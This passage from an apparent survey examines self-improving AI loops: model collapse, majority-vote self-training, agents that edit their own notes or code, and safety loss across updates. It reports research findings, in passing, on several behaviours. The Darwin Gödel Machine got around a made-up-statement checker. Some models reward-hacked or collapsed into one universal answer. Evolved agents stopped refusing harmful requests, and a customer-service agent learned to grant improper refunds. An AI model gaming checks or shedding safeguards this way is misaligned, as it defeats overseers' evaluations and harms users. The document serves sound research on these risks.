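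Random sampling alone reduces variety slowly. If each round replaces the data with $M$ new answers, the probability that two random answers are of different types is multiplied by $1 - 1/M$ per round on average. This probability halves in 69 rounds with 100 answers per round, and would take about 5,500 rounds to halve with 8,000, the number of questions R-Zero's proposer writes per round. A reinforcement-learning update also starts from the existing weights, so a method that is missing from one batch isn't lost from the model. If a loop loses much of its variety within a few rounds, the main reason is probably that training favours answers that are already common.

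### Replacing old data or adding to it

The first studies of collapse mostly assumed that new data replace old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when they trained on the original data plus all the synthetic data generated so far.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose each model only estimates an average, and the next batch of data scatters around that estimate. Let $v$ be the expected squared error from sampling one batch. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another $v$, and the total after $n$ batches is $nv$. If the model averages all the batches instead, batch $n$ has only $1/n$ of the weight and adds $v/n^2$, which gives

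$$v\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

After 100 batches, the error is $100v$ if each new batch replaces the earlier data and about $1.64v$ if the batches accumulate, even though only one of the 100 is real. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* found the same contrast in three other settings, including fine-tuned language models.

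Other results sound much more pessimistic, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of real data. By that standard, accumulation fails badly in the example above, because 100 real batches would have reduced the error to $v/100$. Keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, but it doesn't make synthetic data as useful as real data.

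### What a verifier changes

Self-evolving agents rarely train on everything they generate, and filtering changes the result. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a model that estimates some unknown quantities. A verifier accepts or rejects each generated data point according to how well it fits the verifier's own estimate, $\theta_c$, and the next model trains only on the accepted points. With plenty of data and a single quantity, the process behaves roughly like

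$$\theta_{k+1} - \theta_c = \rho\,(\theta_k - \theta_c), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

where $\theta_k$ is the model's estimate after $k$ rounds. Each round closes part of the distance to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier closes it faster, but the endpoint is the same.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, the model starts at 6 and $\rho$ is one half. The model's estimates are 6, 8.5, 9.75, 10.38 and 10.69, and they continue towards 11. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. Unlike the theories of self-improvement in the previous section, this one can produce a peak followed by a decline. It can't explain every decline, though, because some of the loops that declined scored answers against true ones.

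Yi and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, using a verifier to keep the best 10% for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator's best score on a measure of distance from real images was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined, and without a verifier it fell severely. The 60,000-digit verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so it brought a lot of outside information into the loop.

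In their other experiment, a small language model trained for 15 rounds on its own news summaries. Filtering the summaries by similarity to human-written ones raised the model's score until it levelled off. Training without the filter neither helped nor did much harm, probably because the model always wrote its most likely summary and so had little to learn from it. The unfiltered result seems to conflict with the claim in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that training only on synthetic data makes collapse inevitable, although 15 rounds may be too few for collapse to appear.

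A filter can also reduce variety. In the digit experiment, the verifier disproportionately rejected images that were hard to generate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that biased selection can speed up collapse.

### Mistakes that win the vote

When the solver's majority vote serves as the verifier, training the solver also changes the verifier. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time. A majority vote among 31 attempts picks the wrong answer about 71% of the time. Once training raises the wrong answer's share to 60%, that answer wins about 87% of votes, and at 70% it wins 99%. Early on, a lucky vote can still push the model back towards the right answer, but that soon becomes very unlikely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training for agreement with the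 model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether it is right or wrong.

R-Zero is an obvious test case for this effect because it trains its solver on majority votes. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of its pseudo-labels after each round, using GPT-4o and then Gemini as the judge. The table shows their results for the model with 4 billion weights, in per cent except for the mathematics score. The third column of figures shows how well the first-round solver, kept unchanged, answered each round's questions.

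| Round | Label accuracy (GPT-4o) | Label accuracy (Gemini) | First-round solver's accuracy | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 59.0 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 53.0 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | – | 46.5 |

Most of the fall in label accuracy seems to come from the questions getting harder. By GPT-4o's judgement, label accuracy fell 16 points over three rounds, while the unchanged solver's accuracy fell 12. Later solvers scored 57% and 61% on the first round's questions, about the same as the first solver's 59%. If the model had been learning its own mistakes on a large scale, those scores should have dropped, though a test with only 200 questions per round could have missed a small effect. The two judges also differ by 8 to 14 points, perhaps partly because they marked different samples, so the trend is more reliable than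 the exact accuracy figures.

Label accuracy doesn't predict when the loop will fail. Huang and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and their label accuracies were within four percentage points of each other in any given round. Yet the smallest model performed best in the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, and the largest did so in the third, when 49% were right. The researchers suggest that loss of variety or growing bias may matter more than the amount of label noise.

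Two other loops help separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of a model reinforcing its own answers. In *AERO* (2026), whose proposer also writes harder questions over time, majority-vote accuracy fell to 35% by the fifth round. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with some labelled data and then labels a fixed pool of questions, and the accuracy of its pseudo-labels rose over three rounds. Training on pseudo-labels therefore doesn't always make the next labels worse. The outcome depends on whether the solver improves faster than its questions get harder.

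### The same answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of self-confirming error. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times and rewarded the attempts that matched the most common answer. The problems came from people, so the experiment tests the voting separately from any trouble with a model that writes problems.

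At first this worked about as well as training on true answers. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from past AIME competitions, the model's peak score on held-out tests was about double its starting score and close to that of a model trained on true answers. On a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model reached about 75% of the final score of the model trained on true answers. Its score peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

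During the collapse, the reward jumped towards its maximum as accuracy fell. After 1,200 updates, the model was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. Because all its attempts agreed, they all earned the full reward, so the training had succeeded at the task the reward defined. At 16 problems per update, the peak came before the model had seen the whole set once, so repeating problems can't have caused the collapse.

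This differs from a wrong majority on one question because the same habit determines the majority answer to every question. The model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model gave 0 as its final answer after 846 steps of training on science questions. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but then answered 0.

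Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon gave one consistent answer to each problem, and once all its attempts agreed, it had nothing left to learn from. Any wrong answers remained but could not spread. On a large set, new problems keep producing disagreement, and the researchers suspect that this constant pressure pushes the model towards giving the same answer to every problem.

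### Which errors die out

Training removes a mistake if attempts that contain it get less reward than attempts that don't. Voting removes scattered mistakes this way because an answer that few attempts share gets no reward. Random errors by an outside verifier also tend to cancel out, as long as right answers are still rewarded more often than wrong ones. In STaR, faulty reasoning that only sometimes reaches the right answer becomes rarer because it is rewarded less often than sound reasoning.

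Errors become more common when the attempts that contain them get higher rewards. When rewards are set by voting, the most popular wrong answer to a question is reinforced in this way, and a universal answer such as 1 is reinforced on every question at once. A fixed verifier's bias is less dangerous because the model moves towards it and then stops. If the verifier also learns from the model, the process has no fixed endpoint.

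The loss of variety follows neither pattern. Nothing rewards the model for losing a rare method, but once it has almost stopped using that method, little in a closed loop can bring it back.

### How well the remedies work

Stopping early is the easiest remedy with good evidence. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their large problem set, about 174 problems with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those peaked. At that point, scores on the other tests were close to their best. The novelty rule from Wang and colleagues serves a similar purpose without needing true answers. Stopping early preserves the gains already made but can't add new ones.

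Freezing the judge prevents the feedback from drifting. When Shafayat and colleagues used fixed pseudo-labels from the starting model, training stayed stable and the model performed about as well as the version trained on fresh votes, which became unstable. The starting model's mistakes remained in the labels but couldn't increase. J-Zero did gain from retraining its judge, but that judge learned from pairs of answers produced in different ways, which gave it some evidence beyond the solver's current judgments.

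Easier problems also help. Training on the third of the problems where the starting model's votes agreed most often prevented collapse for three passes through the data, and performance was comparable to training on the full set with true answers. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, didn't collapse on the easy problems either. But the reward quickly settled at about 0.9, so most attempts already agreed and provided little signal for further updates. Shafayat and colleagues say longer training could still cause collapse, so the easy problems may only have delayed it.

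A more independent check slows the growth of errors. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares the model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version, so a mistake that depends on the wording gets less support. In tests on three Qwen models, accuracy fell sharply under plain voting but stayed stable with this method. In *AERO*, a check based on independent corrections remained much more accurate than voting, though its accuracy also declined over the five rounds. Separating the roles of proposer and solver also helps. When Huang and colleagues used one model for both, only 33% of its third-round labels were right, compared with 49% for two separate models. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

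Diversity penalties help to a limited extent. R-Zero's penalty for repeated questions added about three points to its mathematics score, but performance still declined in the fourth round. The penalty applies to the questions, so it can't restore methods that have disappeared from the solver's answers.

Most of the evidence on replaying old data comes from models that imitate their training text, and Shafayat and colleagues regard it as an open question how far those findings apply to reinforcement learning. The effect of replay also depends on what the old data contain. Original answers that people have checked can correct the model, but old pseudo-labels preserve the mistakes the model was making when it produced them. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by accumulating only examples that a strong outside labeller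 has answered. It also retrains from the same base model each round, so damage to one model's weights doesn't carry over to the next.

Outside data has the largest measured effect, but new questions and new answers have different effects. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a system that reasons about satellite images, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds on a fixed pool of unlabelled questions, then began to level off. When the pool doubled at each stage, accuracy kept rising. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, training collapsed despite a steady supply of unlabelled questions. New questions let training continue in whatever direction the feedback pushes the model, so they help only if the feedback is good.

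Training on true answers can reverse the growth of errors. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, Qi and colleagues found that a round of training on true answers brought the model's score to 53.2% when it followed one round of self-training and to 52.6% when it followed two. After so few rounds, the mistakes the model had picked up were still easy to correct.

Results from R-Zero hint that waiting longer to train on human-provided answers can lower a model's final score. Huang and colleagues took the solver after each round of R-Zero and trained it further on mathematics problems with such answers. After this extra training, the 4-billion-weight model scored 50.6 if it had completed one round, 51.3 after two and 49.6 after three, even though its score before the extra training was highest after the third round. The 8-billion-weight model showed no such drop and reached 56.8 after three rounds.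 The smaller model may have been losing something useful before its benchmark scores showed it, although the 1.7-point drop could also be noise.

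## Can an agent improve without changing its weights?

A mistake trained into a model's weights is hard to find and remove. An agent can avoid this problem by changing only the scaffold around the model. It still generates its own data by recording its attempts, but it uses those records to write notes or code instead of training on them.

These records can also contain facts the model never had. Suppose an agent learns by trial that a calendar tool returns only 20 entries per page. That fact came from the tool, so the limits on what a strictly closed loop can learn don't apply. The agent can use the fact immediately by putting it in the next prompt.

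### Notes that grow one entry at a time

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a memory loop called ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each with a piece of advice and counters for how often the advice has helped or misled. One model plays three roles. As the generator, it attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries were useful. As the reflector, it reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong. As the curator, it turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

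The model never rewrites the whole playbook, because that can destroy it. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite its entire memory at every step. In one run on AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out through simulated apps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse". Something similar happened to the expert-written skill documents that models rewrote repeatedly without feedback, but in the AppWorld run most of the loss came in a single step.

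With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without the right answers, the reflector had to rely on signals such as whether the code ran, but the score still reached 57.2%. GEPA, a method that evolves a single prompt, reached 46.4% with access to the right answers. A simpler version of ACE, with no separate reflector and only one pass through the tasks, reached 55.1%, so it achieved about three quarters of the full version's gain.

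ACE depends on feedback as much as the training loops do. One test involved labelling items in financial reports, where a wrong label produces no error message. An agent that updated its playbook during the test improved from 70.7% to 76.7% when it saw the right answers, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. On a test of financial calculations, however, it gained 11 points without seeing the answers.

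A shared playbook can also cause trouble because a rule that helps with one family of tasks may hurt another (*RIZZ*, 2026). The *RIZZ* system keeps separate playbooks and moves a rule into the shared one only if the rule has worked across several branches.

### A supervisor that steers and saves lessons

ACE learns from an attempt only after it ends, so the lesson can't help that attempt. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into a worker and a supervisor that run on the same fixed model. The worker does the task and sends the supervisor reports and questions. The supervisor can send back guidance or stop the worker, and it saves useful procedures and common mistakes for later workers to load.

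In one task, a worker split a calculation across several processors but had each processor add the same constant before summing the results. The total therefore included the constant several times. The supervisor spotted the error and told the worker to add the constant once, after the sum.

Without any saved lessons, PILOT passed 71.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using the model GLM-5.1. Pi, the coding agent that PILOT extends, passed 65.7%. The researchers read through the successful runs and could credit steering with only 2.3% of them, or about three runs. PILOT's lead over Pi was 11 runs out of 178, so something else in the design, or chance, must explain the rest. With a second model, Kimi-K2.6, steering helped in 10.6% of successes, enough to account for PILOT's smaller lead over Pi with that model.

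Xiao and colleagues tested the saved lessons by going through the 89 tasks 21 times, carrying forward what the supervisor had written during successful runs. The best pass rate rose from 66.3% to 80.9% with GLM-5.1 and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. Average output per task fell from 28,500 to 16,300 tokens with GLM-5.1 and from 41,900 to 22,100 with Kimi-K2.6.

The pass rates probably overstate the improvement because they compare one first attempt with the best of 21. Measured from GLM-5.1's separate score of 71.9%, the gain would be 9 points instead of 14.6. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since Pi gained only 2.3 points by the same measure. The drop in token use is more convincing because those figures are averages.

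It is less clear what the agent learned. It saw the same 89 tasks every time, so some of its lessons may be notes on how to solve particular tasks. Lessons were also kept or dropped based on results from the benchmark's own checker, although the checker was not used to write them.

### An agent that edits its own code

Notes change only what the model reads. An agent that can edit its own code can also change its tools and the order in which it works. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different team from ACE's, built a loop of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with a test on coding problems:

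1. The loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have few descendants, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add that feature.
4. The new version attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

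Keeping weaker versions proved useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

In 2025, 80 rounds of revising an agent's scaffold, the code around its models, raised its score on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Both scores are modest compared with those of newer models, but the models inside the agent stayed fixed, so the gains came from the scaffold. One change let the agent view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. Another had it try a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt.

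Editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding might also get better at improving itself. The researchers tested this by having the original agent make all the edits. That version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?") by the tech blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026). About two thirds of the gain, then, didn't require the agent making the edits to improve. The other 11 points suggest that better agents made better edits.

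The loop could not edit its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Ren and colleagues describe, evaluates a version by all its descendants, because the version that codes best may not produce the best descendants.

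卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that when the goal was to reduce made-up statements, the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes got around the check that detected them instead of making its answers more accurate.

### Stuck after nine improvements

*Toward Self-Evolving Data Agents for Autonomous Data Analysis* (Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes a loop that improves an agent's scaffold without keeping an archive. The agent answers questions about databases, spreadsheets and documents. In each round, a coding agent reads the records of failed attempts and edits the scaffold, and the loop keeps the edit only if the average score on the tasks doesn't fall.

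Nine rounds of edits raised the agent's score from 0.359 to 0.717 while the small Qwen model it runs on stayed the same. Nearly half of the gain came from the first edit, which made the agent inspect the data and write a plan before doing anything else. Progress then stalled at what Zhu and Chen call a "stationary point". The score rose to 0.765 when a person added a tool for turning documents into tables, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

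Zhu and Chen name overfitting as the other main weakness, and two of the edits show how it can happen. The benchmark deducts a little credit for unnecessary columns, so the loop added a component that trims them. That helps under this scoring rule but may not help someone who wants the extra columns. Another edit raised the score by removing task-specific material from the instructions. The paper reports scores on a single set of 50 tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

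### Eight days of AIDE²

In July 2026, the AI start-up Weco released AIDE², a system that guards against overfitting more carefully (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which improves other programs, such as the code that trains a machine-learning model. The inner agent sees a public score while it works, but a hidden score on separate data determines whether the outer agent's rewrite is kept. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so a rewrite can't score higher just by spending more.

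Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, which raised the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human engineering, scored 0.749. In two more runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The final version also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. They covered programming contests, machine-learning contests, research code and weather forecasting, the last of which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the hidden grade was a useful but imperfect guide to performance on other tasks.

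An engineer might have made many of the same improvements. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its full history in every prompt. The final version switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. It also has a rule for ignoring lucky scores. The rule never changed a choice when the researchers replayed the runs, which suggests that loops like this can accumulate code that has no effect.

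The final version includes an edit that stops the scoring script for one task from crashing whenever a single test case fails. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair and not an exploit, which seems fair, but part of the rise in the hidden grade may reflect fewer crashes instead of better research. The four outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

The researchers also measured reward hacking, raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They asked agents to speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the code also ran faster in a real program. The original agent's speed-ups failed this check in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final version and 39% for the production agent. The final version had nine fewer failures than the original agent, but only three fewer than the production agent.

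The eight-day run doesn't test whether the agent became better at improving agents, even though the paper's title implies recursion. Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, and none of the new versions took over that job. A separate "ignition test" had the version from step 47 do the rewriting and compared it with the production agent over three runs each. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The new version got there in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

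### Searching for a workflow, then training on it

An agent can also use a better scaffold to produce better training data. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with MASS, a method that alternates between changing the scaffold and changing the weights.

First, the model searches for a good workflow for each research task. A workflow is a set of written instructions for a lead copy of the model on which helper copies to call, in what order, and what each must return. The model tries one, compares the result with its best so far, and writes a new one. It then attempts each task 18 times with the best workflow, ranks the results itself, and trains on the top 15. The training data leave out the workflow text, so the model learns to organise helpers without instructions. Qwen3.6-27B successfully delegated work in 1 of 110 attempts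 before training, 48 after one cycle, and 87 after two.

Outside judges preferred the trained model's work to the original's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two, but on only three test tasks. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. Scores rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on a test of machine-learning research, but only from 28.8% to 31.7% on one of scientific programming. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the noise.

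The model's judgement improved too, although it trained only on records of solving tasks. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%. It also seems to have improved at designing workflows. When the original model carried out both sets of workflows, those from the trained model's search gave the better result in 64% of comparisons. This is some of the more direct evidence that a loop can produce a better improver, but the model had trained on most of the tasks in that comparison.

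### Comparing notes, code and weights

How long scaffold edits take depends on how much testing they need. ACE built its AppWorld playbook in under three hours with 357 attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks for one run because it tested each new version on a benchmark. By comparison, the training step in the first MASS cycle took 19 hours on six H100 chips, not counting the search for workflows or the attempts that supplied the data.

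Notes also add to the cost of every task because the model has to read them each time, while a trained model needs no extra text. Caching reduces this cost. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from the provider's cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%.

Notes are the easiest change to undo. Someone who finds a wrong or outdated entry in ACE's playbook can delete it and leave the rest. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning to improve itself, step by step?") points out that an agent without its memory goes back to its original ability. Restoring older weights is just as simple, but it discards everything the model has learned since. Code falls in between. Old versions are easy to restore, but Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of their final agent matter, so removing one change is riskier than deleting a note.

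A scaffold can also move to a different model, which a change to one model's weights can't do. The best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine kept much of their advantage after such a move, and some of it on a different benchmark:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, model changed to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
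| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Transfer between tasks was less even. Evolving on SWE-bench improved Polyglot scores almost as much as evolving on Polyglot did, but evolving on Polyglot raised SWE-bench scores by only 4.5 points. Ren and colleagues expect gains from training to transfer more widely than gains from scaffold edits. These experiments don't clearly support that, since AIDE²'s rewritten code helped with weather forecasting while MASS's trained weights didn't help on Terminal-Bench.

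The fixed model limits what a scaffold can achieve. With the same code, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 33.0% on that benchmark with o3-mini, 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In MASS, the trained model beat the original in 71% of comparisons when both followed the same workflow.

Loops can stall well below that limit, as the hand-made document tool showed. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, say that self-editing systems tend to improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement. Lee and colleagues found that the quality of the editor also matters. They got good workflows much sooner with a stronger model as both editor and judge, while replacing only the judge helped less.

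Training can raise the limit, but it brings back the risk that the model will learn its own mistakes. MASS uses the model's own rankings to choose its training records, and two cycles are too few to show whether errors would build up.

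## Do an agent's safety and goals survive repeated updates?

Most of the loops described so far keep a change if it raises a score for correct answers, passed tests or finished tasks. The scored tasks include no harmful requests, so the agent's score doesn't drop if it becomes less willing to refuse them.

Let $U$ be the score and $S$ a measure of how safely the agent behaves. A small training step that moves the weights in the direction $\nabla U$ changes safety by about

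$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,\nabla S \cdot \nabla U$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The product is positive if the changes that raise the score also make the agent safer, and negative if they make it less safe. Nothing in the loop controls which it is. If an agent scores better by pressing on where it used to stop, the same step can make it more capable and less safe.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. They looked for it in agents that train their weights, save memories, redesign their workflows or build tools.

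### Agents before and after evolution

The table shows some of their results as percentages. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code. For SEAgent, which operates a computer, a higher number is worse.

| What changed | Agent and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Safe replies on HarmBench | 64.0 | 59.5 |
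| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-14B-Base | Safe replies on HarmBench | 64.8 | 57.0 |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7B coding model | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 31.3 | 0.6 |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 14B coding model | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5 | 55.3 |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4 | 54.4 |
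| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3 | 5.6 |

The Absolute Zero models trained only on Python puzzles, yet all four became less safe on all three general benchmarks, by 3 to 12 points. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. SEAgent also stopped refusing some requests it had refused before training. For example, it opened an editor and began work on inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers.

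These results don't show that self-generated data caused the decline. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safety, but they don't compare their agents with the same models trained on human-written tasks. Absolute Zero's starting models had also received little of the safety training that chat models get, so their refusals may have been unusually easy to lose.

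SE-Agent's weights stayed fixed while it worked on 50 software bugs for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 87 of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 159. The paper calls this a 45% reduction, but it is a drop of 45 percentage points. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and about a quarter of the replies with the new prompt were neither refusals nor full successes. The new prompt also told the agent to use its strategies to complete the current task, which may explain some of the change.

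In another test, a customer-service agent learned from 100 rounds of simulated conversations. It behaved well until about round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Seven leading models made similar mistakes when Shao and colleagues wrote their memories for them. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. But the researchers chose misleading memories, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

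AFlow's low refusal rate has a simpler explanation than a change in the model. Over 20 iterations of improving a workflow for ordinary coding problems, the loop went from generating one answer per problem to generating three independent answers and picking the best. Suppose each answer is a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the last step always picks code over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three answers are refusals, or $0.363^3 = 4.8\%$ of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%. The match is probably partly luck, since refusals tend to cluster on the same requests, but it shows how a harmless-looking edit to the workflow can remove most refusals while the model stays the same.

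The tool tests didn't compare the agents' safety before and after an update. In one test, eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to build a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive. The second was similar and called for the same tool, but using it carelessly would be dangerous. The agents acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of the second tasks. The experiment doesn't test whether they would have done as badly by writing new code each time. In a separate test, agents turned public software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools, and even the most careful model rejected only 7.3% of the projects.

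### Harmless memories and fewer refusals

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a later experiment by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Absolute Zero team) let agents save memories from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. The researchers also replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length, one of the controls that the SE-Agent test lacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

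| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

A longer prompt had little effect, so most of the rise came from the content of the memories. The more memories GPT-4o retrieved at once, the more often it acted unsafely. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a memory of a successful task describes how to carry out the task but rarely when to stop.

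Part of the rise comes from the agent getting better at tasks in general, including harmful ones it doesn't refuse, rather than becoming more willing to do harm. The agent had previously failed at some harmful tasks because its output was in the wrong format, and a memory fixed the format. This was the main cause in up to 17% of the newly unsafe browser cases and in 18% to 39% of those in a simulated household.

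The agents became less safe early on and did not recover. In runs of more than 800 steps, their safety kept declining. The study did not compare the agents' memories with worked examples written by people, so it is unclear whether it matters that the agents wrote them.

### When experience rewards the wrong habit

In the examples so far, the harmful behaviour was a side effect of learning to finish tasks. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose experience directly rewards them for dropping a trained behaviour. It uses the term "alignment tipping" for the point at which experience outweighs the training.

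Han and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool, one with preference tuning and one with group-relative scoring. In their single-agent experiment, each model chose between solving a math problem directly, with a penalty of 0.2, and using the tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The agents went through up to five rounds of easy problems, with their past choices and rewards in the prompt, before attempting hard ones. Their weights didn't change during these rounds.

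| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after 5 rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, preference tuning | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, group-relative scoring | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

The training gave the model a better start, but the benefit was gone after five rounds. The trained versions finished slightly less accurate than the untrained one.

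Using the tool takes an extra 0.5 off the reward, so on an easy problem it is worth using only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2). On a hard problem, 10 points are enough. Skipping the tool on easy problems was often the right choice under these rewards, so it would be a stretch to say that these agents gave up a value. Their mistake was to carry the habit over to hard problems. An agent could lose a safety habit in the same way if it rarely met a case in which the habit mattered.

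### Agents that learn from each other

A habit can spread through a group of agents faster than one agent would develop it alone, because each agent also sees what worked for the others. Han and colleagues tested this with eight copies of Qwen3-8B that each chose in every round whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had.

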